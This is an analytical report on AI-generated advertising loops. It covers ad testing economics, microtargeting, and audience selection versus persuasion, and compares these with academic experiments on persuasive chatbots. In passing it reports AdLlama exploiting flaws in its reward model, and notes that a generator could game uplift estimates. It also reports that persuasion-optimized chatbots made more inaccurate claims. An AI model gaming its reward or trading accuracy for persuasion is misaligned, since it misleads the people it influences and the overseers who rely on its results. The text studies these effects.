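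Hand-coded features are fairly crude, though. A model trained on millions of comparisons could pick up patterns that nobody thought to code. Meta's AdLlama had a reward model of this kind, which predicted which ads would get more clicks somewhat better than chance, but training data are far more plentiful for clicks than for votes.

### What testing is worth

Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns to estimate how much a campaign should spend on testing ads. They assumed advertising wins one vote for every $200, each new ad costs $15,000 to make, and each test participant costs $2.50. Given the spread in ad effects they found in the archive, a campaign should put roughly 10% to 13% of its media budget into making and testing ads. A campaign with $5 million would then gain about 15,200 votes on top of the 25,000 it would have won without testing. A campaign with $1 million would gain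 about 1,600 on top of 5,000.

By the best-of-N formula, the larger campaign could achieve gains of that size by testing a dozen or two ads, rather than thousands. It benefits more than the smaller campaign because it can afford a better test and then show the winning ad to more people. Hewitt and colleagues therefore think that testing increases the influence of money in elections.

Generating ads with AI would remove much of the $15,000, but not the cost of participants, which is $13,500 per ad for 5,400 people. If ads cost nothing to make, the total cost per tested ad would fall by roughly half.

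Four of the paper's eight authors declared a financial interest in Swayable, which sells such tests. The simulations also favor testing by assuming that the ads that do best in surveys do best in real campaigns, and by the same proportion. Hewitt and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this assumption.

Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, make a more cautious assumption. They studied messages encouraging vaccination, and their best guess is that survey effects and field effects have a correlation of only 0.5. That halves the benefit of picking the survey winner. They consider a campaign with a typical budget of $105,000 that tests seven messages on 4,500 people. Their best guess for the spread is 0.4 times the average effect, and in a test of this size the noise is about as large as the spread. The formula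 then gives

0.4 × 1.35 × 0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19

so the chosen message should be about 19% better than average. Making the extra messages and testing them takes about 9% of the budget, which leaves a net gain of about 8%, the same as Tappin and Hewitt's simulation. Under their pessimistic assumptions, the same test reduces the campaign's impact by 8% because the money would have done more good paying for ads. They warn against confusing a large relative gain with a large absolute one.

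Ad platforms can avoid the survey problem by testing on the people they want to reach. But effects in the field are much smaller, which makes them much harder to measure. The *Errata* note puts the survey effects in the 2020 races below the presidency at about 100 times the field effects. If the spread shrinks by the same factor, it falls from 0.47 points to 0.0047. Reducing the noise to that level with a yes-or-no measure of how people voted would require about 113 million voters per ad, far more than any Senate race has. Voting is also secret, so a platform would have to optimize for something it can observe, such as donations or sign-ups.

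### Matching messages to people

An ad system can also look for the best message for each kind of person by running the same selection process separately within each group. This beats using a single overall winner only if different groups have different winners. Coppock and colleagues found little sign of such differences in 2016. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded to ads by similar amounts, although Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones.

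Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured the gain directly in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, a study with over 23,000 participants. They tested a set of messages and used the results to choose which message each type of person should see. In the first experiment, this approach outperformed other messaging strategies by an average of 70% or more. That relative gain is about as large as the gain from picking the best of about 20 ads at the archive's usual spread. But it differed a lot between the two main policies and was smaller in a second experiment.

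Targeting on ideology, age and moral values together did no better than targeting on just one of them, according to MIT Sloan. People's responses to these messages may not differ in more complicated ways. Or combining attributes may leave too few people in each group to identify its best message. In that case, a platform with billions of users might find gains that a study of 23,000 people could not.

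Studies of AI-written messages have mostly found little benefit from tailoring them to the individual. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found that messages GPT-4 adapted to people's demographics and politics were no more persuasive than its best untargeted message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found no clear advantage for tailored messages over one generic message. The AI in these experiments had to infer what would appeal to a person, whereas an ad platform could measure it.

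*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found small gains from matching political ads to people's personalities. The paper estimates that removing a typical mismatch would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. This estimate is based on how persuasive people rated the ads, so it may overstate how many would change their minds.

### If a few ads are exceptional

The best-of-N formula assumes that effects follow a bell curve, on which extreme ads are very rare. If the distribution has fat tails, exceptional ads are more common and testing many ads gains much more. In the example with an average of 2 points and a spread of 1, the best of 10,000 ads had an effect of 5.9 points. If the effects instead follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same general shape but much fatter tails, and the average and spread stay the same, the best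 of 100 ads has an expected effect of about 5.6 points and the best of 10,000 about 19.

Fat tails also change how an advertiser should test, as Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) show in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*. When most of the gains come from rare, unpredictable successes, it makes sense to try many ideas on a few people each, because small tests are enough to detect a very large success. When effects follow something closer to a bell curve and most of the gains come from typical ideas, larger tests of fewer ideas work better.

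It isn't clear which case applies to ads. An archive of 617 ads is too small to show how good a one-in-10,000 ad would be, so the right-hand side of the table for real campaigns is extrapolated. In Meta's email test of 40 AI-refined versions and 10 human ones, a few versions did far better than the rest, which is at least consistent with fat tails. Nineteen-point effects on votes still seem unlikely, because most voters have a firm preference between the parties. People have weaker preferences about an unfamiliar product, so they resist persuasion less.

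### If the generator learns

Every calculation so far assumes a fixed batch of ads. A generator that learns from results can raise the whole distribution of ad performance, so that its average new ad is as good as the previous winner.

In the same example, suppose the generator writes 100 ads, picks the best, and writes 100 more whose average effect equals that ad's. It then does the same for a third round. If measurement is perfect and the spread stays at 1 point, the best ad in the third round has an expected effect of 2 + 3 × 2.51, or about 9.5 points. Testing 300 ads in a single batch gives 4.9. This gain from building on each round's winner is the strongest reason to think a closed loop could exceed the limits in the tables, and it is why archives of human-made ads can't rule that out.

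Improving on the winning message in each round requires the generator to identify what made it win and to keep producing new ideas that vary as much as the earlier ones. The evidence so far suggests that both are difficult. Training on clicks raised AdLlama's click-through rate by 6.7%, and ByteDance's video generator gained 2.7% from its first round of feedback. Both are real but small shifts in the average. In the offline check of Meta's email system, a second round of rewriting did worse than the first on an independent score. The winner's result may also be partly due to luck, and a generator that imitates it will copy features that didn't help along with those that did.

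### Votes, purchases and time

The effects of commercial ads may vary more than those of political ads. In the archive, ads for the presidential race, in which nearly everyone already knew the candidates, had the smallest average effect and the smallest spread. Few people have strong opinions about a particular wool blanket, so the wording of an ad for one could matter more.

A comparison with website design supports this. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,964 website design tests in which the average change had almost no effect, but the standard deviation of the effects was 4.3% of the outcome's standard deviation. For presidential ads, it was about 0.7%. The effects of website changes therefore seem to vary about six times as much, although some of that difference may be measurement noise, and the tests were of web pages rather than ads.

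The timing of the measurement also matters more for votes than for purchases. People in the surveys answered questions about their vote right after seeing the ad, but effects on political opinions fade. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with ads that received more than 1.1 million impressions, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. The effects of different ads may also fade at different rates, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, so the ad that wins an immediate test might not be the best one on election day. Fading matters less to a shop, because a customer who buys a blanket right away has already paid before the effect fades.

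## Separating persuasion from audience selection

An ad system rewarded for recorded conversions can keep improving without changing anyone's mind, by showing the ads to people who were already likely to convert. This is called audience selection.

### Two groups of customers

Suppose the blanket shop can reach two groups of people. Those in group A have spent the week comparing wool blankets, and 5.0% of them would buy from the shop even if they never saw its ad. The ad raises this to 5.2%. People in group B haven't been thinking about blankets. Without the ad, 0.5% of them would buy, and the ad raises this to 1.0%.

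| Per 1,000 people reached | Recorded sales | Would have happened anyway | Caused by the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| Group B | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The ad causes two and a half times as many sales in group B as in group A, but an optimizer rewarded for recorded sales chooses group A, which records 52 sales per 1,000 people against group B's 10. If the campaign starts by showing the ad to 10,000 people from each group, it records 620 sales, 70 of them caused by the ad. Once it shows the ad to 20,000 people from group A instead, it records 1,040 sales, 40 of them caused by the ad. The shop's report shows a 68% improvement, although the ad's wording is unchanged and it now causes 43% fewer sales.

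Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, describe the same problem in general terms. A delivery system may pick people who are likely to convert without the ad over people whose behavior the ad would change more. But if the people who are already interested also respond most to ads, the optimizer is right to pick them whether the goal is conversions or changed behavior.

An ad's audience can change even when the ad stays the same. Meta recently began letting app advertisers optimize for the value of purchases over 28 days instead of only seven. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Meta extends in-app purchase value optimisation window to 28 days*, Meta claimed that the games company Playrix got 60% more in-app purchases with the longer window. Playrix's Ilia Simanov said the longer window "finds a different audience", made up of high-value players whom the seven-day setting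 had missed. He didn't mention any change in the ads.

The platform's rules also affect which conversions are recorded. Jon Loomer (2025) explains that, by default, Meta counts a conversion if someone clicks an ad and converts within seven days, or sees it without clicking and converts within a day. If someone in group A was already going to buy the blanket tonight and sees the ad this afternoon, Meta attributes the purchase to the ad.

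### How wording changes the audience

When a platform tests two different ads, divergent delivery adds to the problem. The platform shows each ad to a different mix of people, so the ad with the better result may have had an audience that was already more likely to convert.

Braun and Schwartz observed different ads reaching different audiences in the summer of 2018, when they tested job ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook randomly chose which of 14 ads each person could see, but its delivery system then decided who saw one. The ads reached 96,150 people over three weeks. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the ads picturing a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw the ads picturing a patrol officer. The difference is small, but Facebook has much more data about people than their gender, and the researchers couldn't check whether the audiences differed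 in other ways.

Researchers with access to Meta's data compared the audiences within each of 181,890 A/B tests, which compare versions of a campaign (*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025). They used 14 ordinary characteristics, such as age, and 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize what it knows about a user. The averages differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference, in 22% of the comparisons. The figure was 0.16% in 3,204 holdout experiments, which Meta calls Lift tests and which include a group that doesn't see the ad.

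Some of the 22% comes from advertisers who deliberately gave the two versions different audiences or budgets. Among tests with matching settings, 14.4% of the comparisons exceeded the threshold when the campaigns optimized for conversions, and 5.1% when they optimized only for awareness. In a conversion campaign, the delivery system looks for likely buyers for each ad, so it makes sense that the audiences differ more. The five authors, four of whom work for Meta at least part-time, describe divergent delivery as intentional, since an advertiser usually wants to know how an ad will perform under normal delivery, whatever the reason for its performance.

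Divergent delivery can even make the worse ad win. Braun and Schwartz imagine two ads, one built on words and one on numbers, shown to an audience of "poets" and "quants." In this version of their example, the figures for each ad's effect exclude people who would have converted anyway.

| | Effect on poets | Effect on quants | Quants among people reached | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ad | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
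| Numbers ad | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The "words" ad works better on both groups, but the "numbers" ad has the higher average because the platform shows it mostly to quants, who respond more to either ad. This is called a Simpson's reversal. A separate holdout for each ad wouldn't reveal it, because each holdout correctly measures the ad's effect on that ad's audience, and the two audiences are different.

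### What a generator learns from such data

Now suppose that a reward model trains on results like these, and that the blanket shop's "only forty" ad and its loom ad are equally persuasive, with the same effects on groups A and B as in the first example. The delivery system predicts that people already comparing blankets will respond to news of dwindling stock, so group A makes up 80% of the people who see the "only forty" ad and 40% of those who see the loom ad.

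| Per 10,000 people reached | Recorded sales | Caused by the ad |
|---|---|---|
| "Only forty" ad | 436 | 26 |
| Loom ad | 268 | 38 |

The reward model learns to score ads about scarcity much higher. A generator trained on those scores will write more of them, and if the delivery system keeps sending them to group A, the recorded results will seem to confirm that scarcity works better. The loop has learned which words are associated with likely buyers, and in this example it prefers the ad that causes fewer sales. The pairs of texts used to train Meta's AdLlama may have had this flaw, since Facebook probably didn't assign the two texts to users at random.

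Random delivery solves the audience problem, but a system can still credit an ad with sales it didn't cause. Meta's A/B tests count only conversions that its software attributes to an ad, whereas its Lift tests count every conversion in each group. In an A/B test, the same mix of people might see two blanket ads, one with a large button that leads straight to the checkout. People who were about to buy anyway click the button because it is convenient, and the seven-day rule then credits their purchases to that ad. Its recorded conversion rate rises even though no extra blankets have sold.

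Existing generators may have learned more than how to attract likely buyers. An ad that persuades people also gets more recorded conversions, so a reward model trained on ordinary ad data probably learns to reward both persuading people and attracting likely buyers. We can't tell from the recorded results how much of each it has learned.

### The dispute over personality-matched ads

Persuasion is hard to separate from audience selection in a well-known study, *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017). In field experiments that reached over 3.5 million people, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues showed Facebook users ads that matched or clashed with personality traits inferred from their likes. Matching ads got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* calls the result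 "an impressive hint on the power of knowledge about human personality".

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the designs didn't adequately control for other differences that could affect the outcomes. Facebook optimizes the delivery of each ad separately. If it showed the extravert ad and the introvert ad to different kinds of extraverts, some or all of the difference in purchases could come from who saw the ads.

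Matz and colleagues agreed in general that such optimization could threaten the validity of field studies, but in *Reply to Eckles et al* they argued that it was unlikely to explain their own pattern of results. They have a point, because a bias that simply favored one ad would help it with both extraverts and introverts, while they found that each group responded better to the ad designed for it. But the delivery system looks for the best audience for each ad within each group, so it could enlarge a small matching effect. The study is therefore weaker evidence about persuasion than its size suggests, though matching may still have an effect.

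In their reply, Matz and colleagues encouraged others to use Facebook's newer tools for "unbiased A/B testing". Burtch and colleagues' data and the Detroit experiment show that those tools have much the same problem. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues found in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (2025) that marketing researchers were still misdescribing what such tests measure.

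### What happens when advertisers withhold ads

Holdout experiments give the most direct evidence of how much of an ad's recorded success the ad actually caused. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports an experiment in which the online marketplace eBay stopped buying ads on two search engines for searches that included its own name, but kept buying them on Google for comparison. Nearly all the lost traffic (99.5%) came through the free search results instead. People who type "eBay" into a search engine are an extreme case of group A.

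The researchers then stopped eBay's other search ads in randomly chosen parts of the US. They estimated that these ads had a return of −63%, meaning eBay lost most of the money it spent on them, though the margin of error was wide. The ads brought in new and infrequent customers, but most of the spending went on ads clicked by frequent customers, whose purchases the ads barely affected. This resembles the two-group example.

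A famous company has unusually little to gain from advertising, so the eBay result doesn't show that ads in general fail. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*, a later paper by Tadelis and colleagues, including researchers at Meta, found that ad spending significantly increased revenue, purchases and the number of purchasers. Returns were highest for advertisers who collected more sophisticated data and took part in more learning activities.

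Even a real effect can be extremely hard to measure. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analyzed 25 field experiments with large US retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of people. The typical confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so many campaigns could have been either very profitable or a waste of money. Because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot, the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the average, and this variation easily hides the small amount an ad adds.

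Gordon and colleagues tested whether advertisers could save the expense of experiments by using ordinary records to compare people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. In 15 Facebook experiments with 500 million observations, the estimates from these comparisons often differed greatly from the experimental results. They repeated the test on the 663 experiments described earlier, using over 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For outcomes at or near purchase, the median lift was 24% with a modern machine learning method and 64% with a more traditional matching method, against 5% in the experiments. People who see an ad evidently differ from those who don't in ways that these variables don't capture.

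The newest results are more encouraging because the method is trained on experiments. Market Business News' *Ad experiments can help predict which campaigns drive additional sales* reports on a working paper by Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer that uses 2,226 Meta experiments. A model trained on some of the experiments predicted the incremental conversions per dollar in others, and explained 88% of the variation. Last-click attribution, which credits a sale to the last ad the person clicked, explained only 19%. Campaign decisions based on last-click attribution still agreed with those based on the experiments at least 80% of the time. Recorded sales can therefore help advertisers decide whether to run a campaign, even though they are a poor measure of how much it achieved. Moakler works for Meta and owns its shares, and the other two researchers used to work part-time for Facebook.

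Recorded sales can also understate what ads do. If someone sees the blanket on Instagram, then searches for the shop the next day and buys through a search ad, last-click attribution gives Instagram no credit. PPC Land's *Meta's suite of truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact* reports Meta's claim that ordinary attribution assigns 31% of the conversions its ads cause to other channels. To correct for this, Meta recommends multiplying its recorded results by at least 1.45, about what the 31% implies. Meta benefits if advertisers believe this, but attribution does miss some sales in this way.

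### A test that would separate the two

To find out whether one blanket ad persuades people better than another, the shop and the platform would have to do the following:

1. Randomly assign people to see the "only forty" ad, the loom ad or no ad from the shop.
2. Give both ads the same budget, bid, schedule and target audience, and the same objective of reaching as many people as possible, so the delivery system has no reason to look for likely buyers.
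3. Show both ads in only one place, such as the Facebook feed, and limit how often each person sees them.
4. Count every purchase in each group, including purchases by people who never clicked.
5. Check that the groups that saw each ad are similar.
6. Subtract the purchase rate in the no-ad group from the rate for each ad, and compare the two results.

The second and third steps come from Burtch and colleagues. Braun and Schwartz think that platforms can't and won't turn off divergent delivery, because it makes money. Burtch and colleagues reply that careful settings can reduce it below what they can detect. They tested five picture ads with these settings, over more than 1.8 million impressions, and found no sign that the audiences differed. But advertisers rarely use such settings. Only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and a search through two more years found another 17. These tests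 all looked balanced or nearly so, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

Outsiders also can't fully check whether the audiences match, because Meta reports only age and gender. Burtch and colleagues advise distrusting a test if any difference in age or gender exceeds 1.5 standard errors. Audiences that pass this check may still differ in other ways.

The same design could test a whole loop. The platform would show ads from the first and tenth rounds to separate random groups under identical settings, and keep a third group that sees neither. If the tenth-round ads cause no more purchases than the first-round ads, the loop hasn't learned to write more effective ads for that audience. Any rise in its recorded conversion rate would have to come from delivery, or from a better fit between the ads and the particular people the delivery system picks.

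Better persuasion is hard to detect because it changes total sales only slightly. If a typical Facebook ad causes two extra purchases per 10,000 people, a 5% lift, then roughly 40 in 10,000 would have bought anyway. Making the ad 20% more effective would raise the total from 42 to 42.4, an increase of 1%. By the rule of thumb for split tests, detecting this would take about 42 million people per ad, several times the size of Gordon and colleagues' median experiment. Showing the ad to people already more likely to buy can easily change recorded sales by much more than 1%, as it did for the blanket shop. An optimizer that uses recorded sales will therefore learn to select likely buyers much faster than it learns to persuade.

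Platforms can get around some of this by pooling data across advertisers. Meta, for example, could test whether mentioning scarcity raises incremental sales across thousands of advertisers, which a single shop couldn't do. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) proposes a way to collect such data cheaply. Advertisers would routinely withhold ads from a random part of every audience, and the accumulated results would be used to train a model of how ads affect individuals.

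### Rewarding only the sales an ad causes

A platform could instead optimize for an ad's incremental effect, called uplift. It would estimate how much seeing the ad raises the probability that a person will buy, rather than the probability that they will buy after seeing it.

In the two-group example, the uplift is 0.2 percentage points for group A and 0.5 for group B, so the optimizer would choose B. If all 20,000 impressions moved from A to B, recorded sales would fall from 1,040 to 200, but the sales caused by the ad would rise from 40 to 100.

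The software also needs the option of showing no ad, because an ad is wasted on someone who will buy anyway. *From Prediction to Incrementality*, an August 2026 paper on targeting at large scale, treats the option of no recommendation as a key difference from ordinary targeting. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) describes a live recommendation system of this kind with tens of millions of users. Its developers trained it on existing holdout groups and report that it needed meaningfully fewer impressions for the same effect.

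Meta sells a version of this to advertisers. If they choose "incremental attribution" instead of the standard setting, Meta optimizes delivery with models that "predict whether a conversion is caused by an ad", according to company documentation quoted in Briefly's *Meta Shares More Info on its Incremental Attribution Tracking*. According to Jon Loomer's *Meta Announces Incremental Conversions Attribution Setting*, Meta said that advertisers in its tests had seen an average improvement of more than 20% in incremental conversions. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), its finance chief, Susan Li, said that the latest model produced 24% more incremental conversions than the standard one, and put the product's annual revenue rate at multiple billions of dollars. Meta's ad revenue that quarter was $58.1 billion. Even $9 billion a year would be less than 4% of ad revenue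 at that rate, so most spending on Meta probably still goes to ads optimized for something else.

Meta hasn't published the experiments behind the 24%, and advertisers are habitually wary of such figures. When the company changed its definition of a click-through conversion in March 2026, Mark Byrne of the agency Brave Bison said there is always tension when platforms are "effectively marking their own homework" (Digiday, *Meta's measurement and attribution updates are welcomed, but not ground-breaking*).

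If the figure is right, Meta's system is getting better at changing what people do. But it can do this by showing the same ads to people like those in group B. Some of those people had never heard of the shop and are glad to find it. Others may be easier to pressure. An uplift model doesn't distinguish between them, because both kinds of people buy with the ad and wouldn't have bought without it.

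Incremental effect would shape how the ads are written only if it also determined which ads the system keeps or what the generator writes next. That would reward persuasion much more directly than anything described so far. AdExchanger's *Smartly Is Planning To Acquire INCRMNTAL Within The Next Few Weeks* reported in March 2026 that Smartly, an advertising software firm, intended to take a step in this direction by using estimates of incremental effect to decide when to pause or replace particular ads. The estimates come from a start-up whose models infer them from ordinary fluctuations in campaign activity, without control groups. As the Facebook comparisons showed, estimates made without experiments can be several times too high. A generator trained to maximize them could learn to exploit those errors, much as AdLlama exploited the flaws in its reward model.

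### How much of the gain is persuasion

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how much of a self-improving ad system's gains come from persuasion rather than audience selection, so persuasion's share is unknown. It could be large for a new product with well-written ads and close to zero for a shop whose ads are mostly shown to people who have already put items in their basket.

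Platforms' published figures are more informative about delivery than about ad content. In the January 2026 call, Li credited a 3% increase in Instagram conversion rates to a new model that helps choose which ads to show. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), she gave the example of Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that had a 13% incremental lift in purchases after it let Meta's software choose its audience, placements and budget. For the tools that make ads, she mainly reported how widely advertisers used them, which doesn't show whether the ads persuaded more people. More than 9 million small businesses had tried at least one, and Meta's video generation tools were bringing in revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year.

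The typical Facebook experiment gives a rough idea of what share of purchases an ad causes. If 42 people in 10,000 buy after seeing an ad and 40 would have bought anyway, the ad caused about 5% of the purchases. That figure covers a whole campaign, and the ad's share of any later improvement in conversions could be higher or lower. The 5% also includes people who only needed to learn that the product existed, so persuasion probably accounts for less.

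## Comparing the loop with academic persuasion experiments

In most academic experiments on persuasion, researchers decide at random who gets which message, so no delivery system can pick out people who were about to agree anyway. The experiments therefore measure persuasion much more cleanly than ad platforms do, but the participants are usually paid volunteers and little is at stake.

### A chatbot trained on changed opinions

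The nearest academic counterpart to the loop is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In the study, 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues, and conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

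The researchers tried several ways to make the models more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for commercial models | 0.6 |
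| Training on the most persuasive past conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The reward model is the part that resembles an ad loop. It is a version of GPT-4o that the team trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. Meta used a similar method for its promotional emails, based on past open and click rates instead of changes in opinion. The reward model raised a small Llama model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

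For commercial models, the gain was about 7% of the average condition's 9.4 points. AdLlama also raised click-through rate by about 7%. The two measures are so different that the match is a coincidence, but in both cases training on results added only a little to an already competent model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models may draft more similar replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose from. They also ran the process only once, without using the improved chatbot's conversations to train a better reward model.

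Making the models more persuasive also made them somewhat less accurate. The reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

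The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, while a single ad shown to everyone has room for one or two. Conversations were more persuasive than even a 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5.

### From opinions to donations

An ad loop learns from what people do, and getting people to act may take different skills from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots encourage 14,779 UK adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points.

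The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.55, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Two other results also suggest that they are. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. And opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

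A loop trained on purchases might become very good at getting people to act on wishes they already have. Opinion surveys would miss this almost entirely.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with professional persuaders. In its first three experiments, AI was more effective at changing opinions than ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. For the fourth, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. Participants had a text conversation with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

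The AI raised the average donation by 21p over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7p. The gap of about 15p is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of 11p to 18p. The claim that AI was three times as effective as the canvassers is much less certain, because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The canvassers also had to type to strangers who couldn't see or hear them, and the money donated was a bonus from the researchers.

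The effects mostly faded. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

The AI's advantage over people also depended on how much it could write. When researchers in one experiment limited it to about 50 words per message and a human's pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Ads are shorter still, which is a reason to doubt that the advantage would carry over to them.

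### Sixteen billion impressions

Academics sometimes get data on the scale of a platform. For *AI in disguise* (2025), Exner, Hartmann and colleagues from Munich, Columbia and Harvard obtained records from Taboola, which places ads on news sites such as MSN. The data covered 73 days in the summer of 2023 and included 305,121 ads from 7,074 advertisers, with more than 16 billion impressions. That summer, Taboola widely released a tool that generates ad images and captions.

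Most of those impressions can't be used to judge whether AI makes better ads, because advertisers chose when to use the tool. The researchers therefore looked for "sibling ads", which the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign and landing page, some with AI images and some without. They found 4,633 of these ads, from 202 advertisers, with about 370 million impressions, or 2% of the total.

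In this smaller set, ads with AI images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for the others. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared sibling ads only with each other. They estimated that ads with AI images got about 7% fewer clicks per impression, with a confidence interval from 19% fewer to 6% more. Among campaigns aimed at purchases, they found no significant difference in the share of clicks that led to a conversion.

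The sibling comparison is the only one in the study that can reasonably be read as causal, but it isn't a randomized experiment. Taboola's software decided who saw each ad, so divergent delivery could have hidden a real difference or created a false one. Exner and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined effect of image and targeting. They think targeting matters less on Taboola than on Meta, because Taboola knows less about its users.

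A summary from the Technical University of Munich emphasizes a different result, that AI ads did best when people took them for human work. This result is a correlation, because the researchers had people rate how artificial each image looked but didn't vary it experimentally. Images that pass for human work may also be better in other ways. BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns*, which covers a later version of the paper, gives the total as over 500 million impressions, so the 16 billion figure is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

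Taboola's tool used two off-the-shelf models, and the paper doesn't describe either of them learning from clicks. The study therefore tests ads made by AI, not ads that improve with feedback.

### The two settings side by side

| | Advertising loop | Persuasion experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback events | Billions of impressions, mostly without any response | 56,283 conversations for the 2025 reward model, with opinions measured before and after |
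| Messages tried | About 640,000 ad variations in the AdLlama test alone | Eight strategies, with 12 to 20 draft replies per turn |
| Length of contact | Often a few seconds, but repeated | Typically 7 to 14 minutes, usually once |
| Outcome | Clicks and recorded purchases | Opinions, and sometimes petitions or donations |
| Persistence | Rarely measured, and unnecessary for a quick sale | About 40% of the effect on opinions after one month in one study, 14% after five to ten months in another |
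| Stakes | People's own money | Opinions, or small sums from the researchers |
| Answering objections | Only by guessing them in advance | Immediate |
| Transparency | The company decides what to publish | Published methods and most data, though not all transcripts |

The loop still has an advantage in data after allowing for the length of contact. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations add up to about 8,400 hours of attention. If people look at an ad for two seconds, 15 million impressions provide the same amount, and the median Facebook campaign studied by Gordon and colleagues had over 22 million. The people in those campaigns were also spending their own money in ordinary life, unaware that anyone was studying the effect of a particular ad.

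But a person who sees a passing ad provides much less evidence than a participant in the donation experiment. A holdout experiment needs about 1.6 million people in each group to reliably detect the effect of a typical Facebook ad. The donation experiment found a clear difference between AI and canvassers with about 2,500 people. Its effects were large, and its participants read the messages and all made a decision about money at the end.

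Those same conditions probably make the experiments overstate AI's effect in the real world. The researchers paid participants and measured the result right after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in all three papers that such engagement may be hard to get outside a paid survey, and few people would spend nine minutes on an ad for a blanket. Some of the interest was genuine, though, since participants in the 2025 study stayed for seven turns on average when they could have left after two and still been paid.

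The experiments could also understate what is possible. They covered few strategies, used a single round of training and mostly included only one conversation with each person about an issue. An ad platform can reach the same person repeatedly for months. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

The evidence suggests that the AI in the experiments persuaded far more people per contact than ads do. It got 6 more people in 100 to donate something than the canvassers did, while the typical ad campaign gets 2 more people in 10,000 to buy. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, since giving away part of an unexpected £1 is much easier than buying a blanket. But nothing in the public data suggests that ad systems are better than the AI in the experiments at persuading any one person, and their influence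 comes mainly from reaching so many people.

### What a hidden ability would require

A platform could still have built a system more persuasive than any it has disclosed. It would have to train its ad generator over many rounds, reward the generator for the sales its ads cause rather than for all recorded sales, and keep getting improvements from each round. No published system appears to do all of this.

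The company would also have to keep quiet about a very large rise in conversion rates. Meta tells investors about a 3% rise, so it would have an obvious reason to tell advertisers about a much larger one. But it might also have a reason not to, because proof that its software had become much better at changing people's decisions would interest regulators.

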